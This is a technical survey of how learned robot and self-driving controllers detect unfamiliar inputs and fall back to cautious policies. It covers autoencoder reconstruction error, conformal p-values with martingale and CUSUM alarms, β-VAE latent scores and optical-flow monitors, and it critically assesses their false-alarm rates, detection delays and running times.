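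The researchers then tested the planner, still trained on data from simulated corridors, on a real car. On a narrow laboratory course with sharp turns and many obstacles, the car took 11.5 seconds with the learned planner and 23.7 seconds with the baseline planner. The baseline often braked to about 1 metre per second because the obstacles hid the space behind them, while the learned planner took most corners at up to about 3 metres per second. This was a single comparison, and the course suited the learned planner because the obstacles blocked the view. A robot with a clear view can drive fast and still obey the stopping rule.

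In another run, the car drove through MIT's Stata Center, which has straight corridors and large irregular halls. The planner found about 100 nearby examples in the corridors but none in the halls, so the car relied on the prior while crossing them.

### The 2017 robot

Richter and colleagues named the hand-written features as one of the main limitations of their planner and intended to replace them with features learned from data. The 2017 robot did this with a deep neural network that predicted collisions from raw camera images. Richter explains in his doctoral thesis of the same year, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, that appearance carries information about places far beyond the range at which a robot can reliably measure shapes. For example, a camera can show the far end of a corridor before the robot has an accurate map of it.

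This change removed the count of nearby examples. Counting similar images instead would work badly, because a slight turn of the robot can change most of the pixels in its picture of the same corridor.

The autoencoder took over the job of testing whether an image was familiar. According to Chen and colleagues, Richter and Roy trained the car's collision network to drive through a hallway and trained a single autoencoder on the same images. They measured its error as the mean squared pixel difference between an image and its reconstruction. To find the 99th-percentile threshold, a designer runs every training image through the trained autoencoder and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. With 10,000 images, the threshold is the 9,900th error.

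The rule fixes the share of training images above the threshold, so it needs no examples of unfamiliar places but also ignores how large their errors are. Chen and colleagues note that the exact threshold isn't critical when familiar and unfamiliar images look very different, because their errors fall into two separate groups. If the groups overlap, a percentile of the training errors doesn't show how many unfamiliar images fall below the threshold. Even a small share of false alarms could mean frequent ones on a moving robot, because its camera takes many images each minute.

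In familiar types of environment, the robot drove 50% faster than its safe baseline. The 2015 figure was 80%, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 2015 result came from simulated corridors and a laser scanner, while this one came from a real robot that navigated by camera.

### A switch in place of a blend

The new system relies entirely on the network's estimate of P (in the 2015 planner's notation) when the reconstruction error is at or below the threshold, and entirely on the prior policy when the error is above it.

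With the switch, the robot drives at full learned speed until the error exceeds the threshold, and then it brakes, so an image just below the threshold gets no extra caution. In the 2015 method, the prior had half of the influence when a situation had only five nearby examples, and the planner could slow down in stages as examples became scarcer. If the error hovers around the threshold, the robot may alternate between the two modes, which a good switching design has to prevent.

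The switch also ignores everything the network has learned whenever an image counts as novel. In a corridor with unusual wallpaper, the 2015 formula would still let any relevant examples from ordinary corridors reduce the estimated risk.

A less obvious change is that the familiarity test no longer depends on the manoeuvre. The 2015 features described a situation and a manoeuvre together, including the speed at the end of the manoeuvre. If the planner had plenty of data about driving slowly in a particular spot but none about driving fast there, it would apply the prior only to the fast manoeuvres. The autoencoder can't detect that the network has never learned about high speed in that kind of place.

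The switch also has the advantage of working with any collision predictor, including networks with no way to count their examples, and it makes the robot's behaviour easier to analyse. While the alarm is on, the robot follows the prior policy exactly, so any guarantee for that policy holds. The blend doesn't ensure this in the middle range, where a few lucky examples can outweigh the stopping rule.

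Both the fallback design and the squared-error score remain in use. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) describes mean squared reconstruction error as the most common score for autoencoder-based novelty detection, and it cites earlier work in which a fallback policy takes over when a learned model's output looks anomalous. Its own method puts the novelty detector inside the planning loop, where the score helps the planner choose actions. This partly resembles the 2015 approach, in which unfamiliarity influenced the choice of manoeuvre instead of overruling it.

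### Learning from cautious driving

To keep the robot from always being slow in new places, Richter and Roy had it collect training images while it followed the prior policy. After further training on these images, the places were no longer unfamiliar and the robot could drive faster there. In his thesis, Richter even deploys the system with no initial training. Every place is then novel at first, so the robot starts out following the cautious prior and gains speed with experience.

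Training the collision predictor requires labels that show which manoeuvres would have ended in a crash. The system derived these labels from its own data (self-supervised labelling), so nobody had to sort the images by hand. The 2015 simulator shows how a robot can obtain such labels without crashing. After driving slowly around a corner, the robot has a map of what was behind it. A search through this map can establish whether the robot would have got round at 6 metres per second, even though it took the corner at 1 metre per second.

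These hindsight labels are especially important in a system with an image-based alarm. If the robot learned only from the manoeuvres it had performed, all its data from a new corridor would come from slow driving. After training on that data, the autoencoder would reconstruct images of the corridor well and the alarm would stop. The robot could then drive fast there, relying on a network trained on no examples of fast driving in that corridor. The 2015 planner would have handled this case correctly, because its count of nearby examples for the fast manoeuvres would still have been close to zero.

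The two networks also have to learn at a similar pace. An autoencoder may need relatively few images to reconstruct a new corridor well, while the collision predictor may need many more to tell safe manoeuvres from dangerous ones. If the autoencoder learns faster, the robot stops treating the corridor as novel before the predictor is reliable there. The earlier planner couldn't have this problem, because it counted the same examples that it used for its predictions. A cautious designer could keep using the prior policy in each new place until the predictor had also passed a test on recordings from there.

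### Deployment in arbitrary environments

Richter and Roy write that their method allows deployment "in arbitrary environments, without concern for whether it has received the appropriate training". This is true only if the novelty detector flags every case where the network's predictions are dangerously wrong, and the prior policy is safe wherever it takes over. If both conditions hold, the only effect of inadequate training is that the robot drives more slowly.

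The tests with a hallway-trained network give limited support for the first condition. Chen and colleagues report that Richter and Roy acknowledged their environment was highly structured and unlike real driving, and did not expect a pixel-by-pixel error to work well if the training images varied more. An autoencoder trained on a narrow range of similar hallways copies them accurately, so the error on anything else stands out.

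Chen and colleagues tested the same kind of score on more varied images. The familiar set came from a collection of over 45,000 real driving images from Mountain View, California, and the unfamiliar set came from a model car on an indoor track. The plain autoencoder's copies were blurry for both sets, and people could not tell from a copy whether the original was familiar. The squared errors of the two sets were also less clearly separated than with their proposed method. Chen and colleagues had an interest in showing that the older method falls short, and their small autoencoder, which encoded 9,600 pixels as 16 numbers, may have been a poor match for city streets. But the result agrees with Richter and Roy's own caveat. If familiar images have large errors, the 99th percentile of those errors is high, and many unfamiliar images will fall below it.

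Learned collision avoidance still depends heavily on where the robot trained. *Collision avoidance from monocular vision trained with novel view synthesis* (2025) describes a two-legged robot on wheels that avoids obstacles using camera images. Its training data included neither corridors nor outdoor scenes. The robot got through corridors, but its avoidance policy was not effective outdoors. A novelty trigger on this robot would therefore have to activate outdoors but not in corridors. If it activated in every new setting, it would slow the robot unnecessarily in corridors.

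*InFeR* (2025) similarly criticizes detectors that are separate from the driving network, arguing that they may not fully capture how the network fails and tend to be too conservative. It proposes building failure detection into the network itself. But it shares Richter and Roy's doubts about the efficiency of ensembles and similar methods, which it says are often too demanding for real-time navigation on a robot with limited computing power.

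The second condition is a prior policy that is safe everywhere, and the 2015 stopping rule meets it only under certain assumptions. The rule guarantees that the car can halt within the free space on its map, which prevents collisions only if that space is really free and stays free while the car brakes. The planner's model assumed a noiseless sensor and a map that doesn't change. A person who steps out of a doorway breaks the second assumption, and an icy floor makes the calculated stopping distance too short.

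More recent evidence supports the decision to base the fallback on measured distances rather than the driving network's own outputs. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) tested several signals as predictors of collisions for simulated agents that follow written directions through buildings. At positions where the agent had not been blocked before, depth measurements predicted collisions with an AUC of 0.714 to 0.851. Signals from the agents' own decision-making reached only 0.478 to 0.645, where 0.5 is chance.

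However, depth missed places where the simulator stopped the agent at the edge of the permitted floor area and no visible surface marked the edge. The agent's movement history identified these edges, but only after the first blocked step. A real robot has a comparable problem at the top of a staircase. A laser scanner that sweeps a horizontal plane detects only open air above the steps, so the map shows free space and the stopping rule allows the robot to drive on. Even if the autoencoder raised the alarm in time, the prior policy would slow the robot but still drive it over the edge.

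## Turning the error into an alarm with a controlled false-alarm rate

At 20 images a second, Richter and Roy's 99th-percentile rule would cause a false alarm every 5 seconds on average, even in familiar surroundings.

To limit false alarms to one an hour by raising the threshold, developers would need an error level that only one familiar image in 72,000 exceeds. Estimating that level would take far more than 72,000 familiar images, and such a high threshold would also miss moderately unfamiliar scenes, however long they lasted. A better alarm would ignore a single high error but respond to a run of moderately high ones. In 2020, Cai and Koutsoukos built such an alarm for variational autoencoders and aimed to give it a well-calibrated false-alarm rate.

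### From an error to a p-value

The method first converts each error into a conformal p-value, the share of calibration images whose error is at least as large. Developers run the calibration images through the autoencoder once and store the sorted errors. If 20 of 2,040 calibration images have errors at least as large as the new image's, the p-value is 20/2,040, or about 0.01. A small p-value means that few familiar images are as hard to reconstruct as the new one.

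The new image and the calibration images are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable, which is true of images drawn independently from one process. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors, so a p-value of 0.01 or less occurs about 1% of the time. This holds for any distribution of errors, whereas a threshold set a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean gives a known false-alarm rate only if the distribution of the errors is known.

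The formula gives a p-value of 0 when the new error is larger than every calibration error, and the next step of the method can't handle a 0. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) adds 1 to both the count and the number of calibration images n, so the p-value never falls below 1/(n + 1). *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) points out that this floor rules out very confident statements. With 2,040 calibration images, an alarm that sounds only when the new error exceeds all the calibration errors would still go off falsely about once in 2,041 familiar images, or every 102 seconds at 20 images a second. Making false alarms rarer than that requires combining p-values.

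### Ten copies of each frame

The encoder of a variational autoencoder outputs a distribution, so Cai and Koutsoukos can draw N codes for each camera frame and decode each one into a copy. Comparing the frame with its N copies gives N errors and therefore N p-values.

A martingale combines the p-values into one number. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit in a fair game and bets that the p-values will be small. Each p-value p multiplies the money by εp^(ε−1), where ε is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how the gambler bets. With ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the money by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged and a p-value of 1 halves it. If the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average factor is 1 and the gambler can't expect to gain anything. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that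 large values of the martingale are therefore evidence that the data is not exchangeable.

The best choice of ε depends on how small the p-values will be, which nobody knows beforehand. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore average over all values of ε:

M = ∫₀¹ (εp₁^(ε−1)) × … × (εp_N^(ε−1)) dε

This mixture martingale becomes large only if many of the p-values are small. Unusually easy images, which have p-values near 1, do not raise it.

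The last step accumulates evidence over time with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a standard procedure for detecting changes. After each frame the detector updates a running total S:

new S = max(0, old S + log M − offset)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold. The offset lowers S while conditions are familiar. The floor at 0 keeps S from becoming negative during a long familiar stretch, because a negative S would delay a later alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos use the logarithm of M because M can be very large.

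One of their settings has N = 10, an offset of 6 and a threshold of 156. Suppose that all ten p-values for a frame are 0.01. Then

M = 10²⁰ × ∫₀¹ ε¹⁰ e^(−46.05ε) dε ≈ 10²⁰ × 10!/46.05¹¹ ≈ 1.8 × 10⁸

The natural logarithm of this is about 19.0, so the total grows by 13.0 a frame. After 12 such frames, or 0.6 seconds at 20 frames a second, the total reaches 156.3 and the alarm sounds. If all ten p-values are 0.5, log M is about −1.6 and the total stays at 0.

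| All ten p-values | log M | Change in the total per frame | Time to the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.6 | stays at 0 | never |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | stays at 0 | never |
| 0.05 | 7.7 | +1.7 | 94 frames (4.7 s) |
| 0.01 | 19.0 | +13.0 | 12 frames (0.6 s) |
| 0.001 | 37.6 | +31.6 | 5 frames (0.25 s) |

The total grows only when the p-value is below about 0.065, so a scene that stays just inside the hardest 10% of familiar images never sets off the alarm, however long it lasts. A single frame with a very high error doesn't set it off either. Because the p-value has a floor, one frame can add at most about 38 to the total with 2,040 calibration images, and about five ordinary frames cancel that increase.

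### The emergency-braking test

Cai and Koutsoukos tested the detector on a simulated car approaching a stopped car. One network estimated the distance to the stopped car from camera images. A second network, trained by trial and error, controlled the brakes using that distance and the moving car's speed. The moving car started about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 kilometres per hour, and the controller was meant to stop it 1 to 3 metres short of the stopped car. In one ordinary run, it started at 26.9 metres per second and stopped after 7 seconds, 1.98 metres from the stopped car.

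The unfamiliar condition was rain, which the simulator sets on a scale from 0 to 100. In this test, rain changed only the camera images, not the tyres' grip. The 8,160 training images and 2,040 calibration images came from runs with settings between 0 and 20. In the 200 test episodes, the rain began at a setting of 10 or less and gradually increased. The 108 episodes in which it stayed below 20 counted as familiar, and the 92 in which it passed 20 counted as unfamiliar. In one unfamiliar episode that the paper describes in detail, the distance estimate was eventually wrong by almost 11 metres and the car hit the obstacle.

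The paper also tests a detector without a decoder, deep support vector data description (deep SVDD). Its network learns to map every training image close to a fixed centre, and the squared distance from that centre serves as the novelty score. A network could trivially meet this objective by mapping all images to the same point. To prevent this, the designers omit constant terms and avoid activation functions with a capped output. They also fix the centre at the network's average output for the training images before this stage of training begins. Deep SVDD can't generate several copies of a frame, so it has only one p-value per frame. The martingale instead combines the p-values of the last N frames, and the alarm sounds when its logarithm, rather than a running total, exceeds a threshold.

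Both detectors flagged all 92 unfamiliar episodes. For each N, the table gives the setting with the fewest false alarms, or the one with the shorter delay if two settings tied. The delay starts when the rain setting passes 20. The last column gives the distance the car would cover during the delay at 26.9 metres per second.

| Detector | N | False alarms in 108 familiar episodes | Average delay | Distance covered |
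|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 | 0 | 19.8 frames | 26.7 m |
| VAE | 10 | 0 | 18.7 frames | 25.1 m |
| VAE | 20 | 0 | 18.5 frames | 24.8 m |
| Deep SVDD | 5 | 1 | 20.9 frames | 28.0 m |
| Deep SVDD | 10 | 0 | 17.8 frames | 23.9 m |
| Deep SVDD | 20 | 0 | 13.3 frames | 17.9 m |

Across the six VAE settings, the detector raised 0 to 2 false alarms, and its average detection delay was 17.6 to 19.8 frames. Deep SVDD was faster in most settings. Cai and Koutsoukos report a delay below 20 frames, or 1 second, but deep SVDD exceeded 20 frames with a five-frame window.

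A delay of 25 metres is a quarter of the starting distance, though this overstates the effect because the car is already braking. In the detailed unfamiliar episode, the rain passed 20 after 2 seconds. If the car had slowed steadily, as in the ordinary run, it would by then be moving at about 19 metres per second with 51 metres left, and it would cover about 16 of those metres before the alarm. The paper gives an average delay but doesn't report the slowest detections, which matter most for safety. The researchers stopped each simulation when the alarm sounded, so the test can't show whether a fallback would have prevented the crashes.

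The false-alarm figures cover very little driving. If the familiar episodes lasted about 7 seconds each, as the ordinary run did, they total less than 13 minutes. Having no false alarms in 13 minutes is compatible with a true rate of one every 4 or 5 minutes. The result is a large improvement on a 1% threshold for single frames, which would have wrongly flagged about 150 frames in that time, but it doesn't show that the false-alarm rate is low enough for a car in daily use.

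### Ten samples of one frame

The case for a controlled false-alarm rate depends on the N p-values for a familiar frame being independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Cai and Koutsoukos argue that they are, because the N copies are exchangeable. But every copy comes from the same frame, so if that frame is familiar but hard to reconstruct, all N errors tend to be large and all N p-values small together.

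Suppose, as an extreme case, that the ten copies of each frame are identical. On 1% of familiar frames, all ten p-values are then 0.01 or lower, and M is at least 1.8 × 10⁸. If the ten p-values were independent, M would reach that value on fewer than one familiar frame in 180 million. Real copies differ from each other, so the actual rate is somewhere between these two, but the theory doesn't determine where.

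This problem occurred in one of the paper's familiar episodes. As the car passed a speed-limit sign, the autoencoder reconstructed the sign inaccurately, the p-values dropped and the martingale rose. It returned to a very small value once the sign was behind the car. Drawing more codes wouldn't have helped much, because the poor reconstruction came from the frame, not an unlucky draw. The effect was smaller with deep SVDD, which averages over several frames. In a follow-up on the same braking system, *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021) acknowledge that fine detail can raise the score even when it has little or no influence on the monitored network's output.

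The thresholds provide another check. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman, 2024) studies a CUSUM that raises an alarm when a martingale has grown by a factor of c since its lowest point. If the observations are independent and come from one distribution, the average time between false alarms is at least c observations. The lowest VAE threshold in the braking test was 42 on a logarithmic scale, or c = e⁴². If the p-values had been independent from copy to copy and frame to frame, false alarms would have been at least 1.7 × 10¹⁸ frames apart on average, or nearly 3 billion years, and the offset should have made them rarer still. But with this threshold, the detector raised two false alarms in the 108 familiar episodes.

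Going from 5 to 20 copies also sped up detection only slightly, reducing the delay by 1.4 frames at settings with no false alarms. Fifteen more independent pieces of evidence per frame should have reduced the delay more.

### Frames in a sequence

Successive frames aren't independent either. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) explains that sequential data can violate exchangeability because each value depends on earlier ones or because the distribution changes over time. Both happen in video from a braking car, since neighbouring frames look alike and the stopped car ahead fills more of the image as the distance shrinks.

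Cai and Koutsoukos recognise the problem for deep SVDD. They use a short window because, they write, a martingale over all frames would keep growing even in familiar conditions. They assume that the camera takes frames so quickly relative to the car's motion that those within the window differ mainly by random noise.

This assumption makes the frames in the window exchangeable with each other, but the p-values require them to be exchangeable with the calibration images too. Ten almost identical frames will have almost identical p-values, so one hard scene can fill the whole window with small p-values. The assumption is also doubtful at high speed, because at 26.9 metres per second the car moves 1.3 metres between frames and 13 metres in ten frames.

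The calibration images have the same weakness. An ordinary run has 140 frames, so if the researchers kept every frame, the 2,040 images would come from only about 15 runs and contain far less information than 2,040 independent images would. Kaur and colleagues avoid this by taking one randomly chosen stretch of 16 frames from each calibration drive. They had 13 drives, so no p-value could be lower than 1/14, or about 0.07. To compensate, they computed 20 p-values from 20 calibration sets, although all the sets came from the same 13 drives.

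Even with independent calibration data, their guarantee covers only one stretch of driving at a time. They write that a guarantee over a whole sequence would require a fresh calibration set for every new input, which takes too much computation in real time. With a single set, every later p-value depends on the same images. If those images happen to be unusually easy, the robot will get too many small p-values for as long as it uses that set. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* shows that this dependence invalidates some standard ways of combining p-values.

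The frames within a drive can depend on each other in any way if each drive counts as one example and the drives are exchangeable. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) takes this approach with a two-armed robot. It reduces each recorded movement to one statistic and flags a new movement whose statistic is higher than all but a chosen share of those from successful movements. A driving robot could use the highest total its CUSUM reaches on each drive. With 99 familiar calibration drives, a threshold at the largest of their 99 maxima would cause a false alarm on at most 1% of new familiar drives. According to the paper, wear, sensor drift and changes in how people operate the robot can break exchangeability even when each example is a whole movement.

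A method that counts drives is slow if it has to wait for several of them. In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) train a network to guess which of two episodes is more recent. If nothing has changed, it can only be right half of the time. Each correct guess multiplies a martingale by 1.46, each wrong one multiplies it by 0.54, and the alarm sounds when the martingale reaches 100. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is then at most 1%. But reaching 100 takes 13 episodes even if every guess is correct. The method could reveal that a fleet's cameras are getting dirty, but it could not stop a car about to crash, and Luo and colleagues say they did not design it for that.

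### Where the thresholds came from

Cai and Koutsoukos chose the offset and the alarm threshold by "a simple search" for settings with an average delay below 25 frames, not from the calibration images. They mention no separate episodes for this search, so they may well have used the 200 test episodes. The reported delays and false alarms would then be somewhat optimistic. With only two numbers to tune and 200 episodes, the bias is probably small for rain of this kind.

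A more serious limitation is that the researchers needed rainy episodes to measure the delay and choose the settings, much as the legged-robot detector needed data from damaged robots. Performance in rain gives little information about how long the detector would take to respond to fog.

Later tests support this concern. Kaur and colleagues ran the VAE detector on simulated drives that gradually turned foggy, snowy or dark. Its AUC was 0.520 for fog, 0.532 for snow and 0.509 for night, all close to chance, while their own detector scored between 0.967 and 0.997 on the same drives. They had a reason to want the older method to do poorly, and may not have tuned it well. But the group that developed the method also reported failures in a 2021 follow-up, where Cai and colleagues removed every training image taken 15 to 45 metres from the obstacle. The distance estimates became badly wrong, and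 a close relative of the original detector missed 11 to 14 of 50 episodes, depending on its settings.

The settings also changed between the two papers. For N = 10, the first paper used an offset of 6 and a threshold of 156, while the second used 4 and 40. Developers who change the autoencoder will therefore probably have to repeat the search.

### Running time

The car in the braking test makes a new decision every 50 milliseconds. The network that estimates distance takes about 4 milliseconds per frame. The VAE detector takes 19 milliseconds with 5 copies, 37 with 10 and 75 with 20. With 20 copies it can process only two of every three frames, although Cai and Koutsoukos describe the running times as much smaller than the control period. Deep SVDD takes about 2 milliseconds regardless of window length, because it evaluates its network once per frame.

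Faster software or hardware can raise the limit. In the 2021 tests, a related detector on a different computer needed about 43 milliseconds for 20 copies, just under the 50 allowed. Another option is to compute scores less often. *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) describes a robot that computes anomaly scores alongside its control software without blocking it. The robot takes ten frames a second and can update the scores every ten frames. This spreads out the computation, but the latest score may be a second old when the robot uses it, which adds to the detection delay.

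### What a false-alarm guarantee covers

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) distinguishes guarantees on the probability of ever raising a false alarm from guarantees on the average time until the first one. No alarm can have both a false-alarm probability below 1 and a finite average time, because a chance of never sounding makes the average infinite. A robot that drives every day can tolerate an occasional false alarm, so the average time is the more natural measure. Even when the average is long, there can be a substantial chance of an early false alarm, so designers need to check that as well.

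In theory, reducing the false-alarm rate adds surprisingly little delay. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the best achievable delay is roughly the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, divided by the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one. If each unfamiliar frame contributes a divergence of 1, allowing one false alarm per hour at 20 frames a second, or one per 72,000 frames, gives a delay of about 11 frames. Allowing only one per thousand hours adds about 7 frames. This calculation assumes independent frames. Frames from a real camera are correlated, so gathering the same evidence would take longer.

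Standard conformal martingales fall well short of this limit. They keep their p-values independent by ranking each new score among all earlier ones, including those from after the change. The unfamiliar scores gradually join the comparison and stop looking unusual. Vovk and colleagues call this decay and consider it inevitable in tests of this kind. Cai and Koutsoukos avoid it by always comparing with the same calibration set, but their p-values are then no longer independent. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes newer martingales that also use a fixed comparison set and subtract a penalty for the errors it may introduce. *WATCH* (2025) proposes martingales that adapt to mild changes in the inputs and raise an alarm for harmful ones.

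All of these guarantees concern false alarms in familiar conditions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) says that its calibration does not guarantee the detection of failures. The calibration also does not prevent alarms in unfamiliar situations that the robot handles well. Achieving either would require data on failures or assumptions about the unfamiliar situations. The paper's guarantee is also an average over many possible calibration sets, so a robot calibrated on one particular set may have a somewhat higher false-alarm rate.

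A guaranteed false-alarm rate is therefore weak evidence of safety. An alarm that ignored the camera and sounded at random on 1% of drives would have a controlled false-alarm rate but miss 99% of dangerous drives. Detection depends entirely on whether danger makes the reconstruction error rise, and calibration on familiar images can't test that. Luo and colleagues note that no useful method can guarantee a detection time in general, because a change may be too small to notice.

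An alarm that correctly reports an unfamiliar scene doesn't mean the robot will crash. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason to predict safety violations directly instead of detecting unfamiliar inputs. Cai and Koutsoukos accept the same limit. In a second experiment, with misleading lines painted on the road, their detectors raised an alarm on every run, including those in which the car did not crash.

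## Other variational autoencoder monitors in cyber-physical systems

Before a self-driving car or delivery drone goes into service, its developers usually have to write a safety case, a documented argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hodge and colleagues describe how learned components fit into a safety case. Engineers start with requirements for the whole vehicle, such as stopping short of obstacles. They work out what each component must do to meet those requirements, then test it. The resulting claim holds only if the vehicle stays within its operational design domain, the range of environments and conditions it is meant for.

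While the car is driving, an assurance monitor provides evidence of whether the car is still in the conditions the tests covered. If the monitor raises an alarm, that claim may no longer apply.

The absence of alerts is informative only if the monitor rarely misses a departure from those conditions, so the safety case also needs evidence about the monitor. Developers would have to show how often it misses unfamiliar conditions, how often it raises false alarms, whether its delay leaves the fallback enough time, and whether it keeps up with the camera when running on the vehicle's own computer. Hodge and colleagues want independent testers to verify learned models on data that the development team could not use in training. It seems reasonable to require the same for an autoencoder, since it is also a learned model. Hodge and colleagues also want a plan for each alert that sets out the immediate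 action, how to assess the impact, and how to fix the cause.

Reconstruction error is an imperfect test of whether a system has left its operational design domain, because it measures distance from the training data instead. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for Europe that meets a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside its domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the training set may contain too few pictures of it. Both signs might raise the error, and a single error value can't distinguish between them, yet they call for different responses. The Chinese sign means the car is somewhere no claim covers, while the rare European sign means a claim that should have held lacks support and the developers need more data.

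### Scoring part of the code

*Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that also reports the likely cause of an alarm, such as heavy rain. While the car is driving, the monitor runs only the encoder on single camera images, so it doesn't compute a pixel error.

The encoder comes from a β-VAE, which puts extra weight on the KL term to encourage the numbers in the code to specialise, so that one responds to rain and another to brightness. The researchers chose β and the code length using the mutual information gap, which measures how much more information the best code number carries about each feature of the scene than the second best. The best combination was β = 1.4 with 30 numbers. Its gap was only 0.0018, where perfect specialisation would give 1, so the best number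 for rain was hardly more informative than the next one.

They then chose which latent dimensions to monitor, using scenes that differed mainly in rain or mainly in brightness. For each feature, they kept the four dimensions whose KL divergence from the standard Gaussian varied most between scenes. The two sets overlapped, leaving five dimensions. The novelty score is the average KL divergence of these five.

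The alarm rule resembles that of Cai and Koutsoukos. It computes a conformal p-value for each frame, combines the p-values from the last 20 frames in a martingale, and keeps a running total with an offset of 14 and a threshold of 100. Two other running totals indicate the cause, each tracking one number in the latent code, one for rain and one for brightness.

The DAVE-2 network steered the test car in a simulator at half a metre per second. An alarm handed control to the simulator's autopilot, which is not a learned controller and gets road information directly from the simulator. Training covered rain and brightness settings up to 50%, and the test scenes raised them to 60% or 75%, or moved the car to a new road. The table shows the effects of scoring fewer numbers and of increasing β. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unfamiliar frames that the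 monitor flags.

| β | Code numbers scored | F1 score | Result for the weaker feature | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | all 30 | 85.89% | 73% | 379 ms |
| 1.0 | 5 | 95.83% | 63% | 75 ms |
| 1.4 | 5 | 96.98% | 96% | 74 ms |

Most of the gain in F1 came from scoring only five numbers, which also cut the running time to just under the 77 milliseconds between frames. This works even with β = 1, an ordinary VAE. The larger β mattered mainly for the feature that the monitor handled worse. The paper labels the 96% figure minimum sensitivity, but its formulas for precision and recall are swapped, which doesn't affect F1. If the researchers calculated the figure as written, it is the share of alarms that were correct, and we can't tell from it what share of unfamiliar frames the monitor missed.

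Scoring the latent code barely shortened the average detection delay, which was 12.6 frames against 13 for monitors that used reconstruction error on the same car. The new monitor used less memory (2.49 GB against 3.6 GB) but took longer per frame than the reconstruction monitors, which needed 53 milliseconds. At the test car's very low speed, a car travels half a metre during the delay, but at the 26.9 metres per second of the 2020 braking test it would travel 26 metres.

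The cause indicator is the more original part. On the new road, where the weather was familiar, the main alarm sounded while the totals for rain and brightness stayed below their thresholds. A developer could use the indicator to switch the car to a radar-based controller only in rain. However, the method can identify only causes that someone labelled beforehand, and any other cause produces an unexplained alarm.

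A small trial with real street images was less convincing. The training scenes contained both cars and pedestrians, and the unfamiliar scene lacked one or the other, though an absence of pedestrians poses little danger. The monitor flagged 65 of the scene's 70 images. It missed the first five while evidence built up, a delay of 2.5 seconds at two images per second.

A KL score is lowest when the code contains no information about the image, so a frame washed out by fog might score as more familiar than the training images.

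### Scoring movement

Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021) argue in *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* that pixel error and the β-VAE score cannot detect unusual movement because they score frames one at a time. A pedestrian running into the road, for example, can look ordinary in every frame, so combining the scores afterwards does not help. The paper also argues that new backgrounds set off many alarms unrelated to safety.

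The monitor scores optical flow, an estimate of how far each small patch of the image has moved since the last frame. The calculation assumes that a patch keeps its brightness as it moves. Seven frames yield six flow fields, which the monitor splits into horizontal and vertical motion. A separate encoder compresses each direction into a code of 12 numbers, and one decoder rebuilds the flow from both codes during training. The score is the KL divergence summed over all 24 numbers. Computing the flow removes most of the colour, texture and distant scenery from the encoders' input.

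The monitor doesn't use a martingale or running total. The researchers set a threshold that catches 95% of the unfamiliar samples, so they needed such samples to set it. They scored separate windows of frames and didn't report an average detection delay, but a window takes 240 milliseconds to fill at 25 frames a second.

They trained one version on 27,519 images from Synthia, a simulated driving dataset, and another on 1,870 real images from nuScenes. On Synthia, the flow monitor's AUC was between 0.980 and 0.992 for rain and hazardous motion, while their own versions of the pixel-error and β-VAE monitors reached at most 0.791 and 0.810. The hazardous motions included a crash ahead, a pedestrian suddenly appearing in the lane, and the car's own turns at junctions. The turns counted as unfamiliar because the training scenes had only straight driving, so part of the flow monitor's success came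 from detecting ordinary turns.

Despite a high AUC, only 48.3% of the alarms for hazardous motion were correct at the 95% setting. Feng and colleagues traced part of the problem to the VAE's prior distribution, whose standard deviation of 1 is far too wide for flow values that cluster tightly around zero. Because a narrower prior makes training with the KL divergence unstable, they replaced the divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which for two one-dimensional Gaussians is based on the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. This change alone raised the share of correct alarms to 66.7%, and fitting the prior to the training data raised it to 82.6%. The share would be lower in everyday driving, where hazards are much rarer than in a test set built around them.

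When the monitors were trained on one dataset and tested on the other, the flow monitor's average AUC fell only from 0.986 to 0.980. For the two older monitors, six of eight tests gave an AUC around or below 0.5, so in those tests they did no better than guessing and sometimes rated familiar images as stranger than unfamiliar ones. Going from simulated to real images is a harsher change than driving in another city, and Feng and colleagues had an interest in the outcome. Even so, a developer who validates a pixel-error monitor on one dataset has little reason to assume that the result will hold on another. Pixel error had the higher AUC in one comparison, 0.871 against 0.834, for artificial rain on real images when training and testing used the same dataset.

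On a workstation, the flow monitor took 7.6 milliseconds per detection and pixel error took 12.7. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer common on small robots, the full version took about half a second. The researchers cut this to 58.3 milliseconds, or 17 frames a second, by using a single flow field and running the networks in 8-bit arithmetic on an add-on chip. But a single flow field covers too little motion, so the version that fits on the small robot loses much of the method's appeal. In tests on the dataset it hadn't trained on, the share of correct alarms for hazardous motion was 37.2% with one flow field and 79.2% with six, even before the switch to 8-bit arithmetic.

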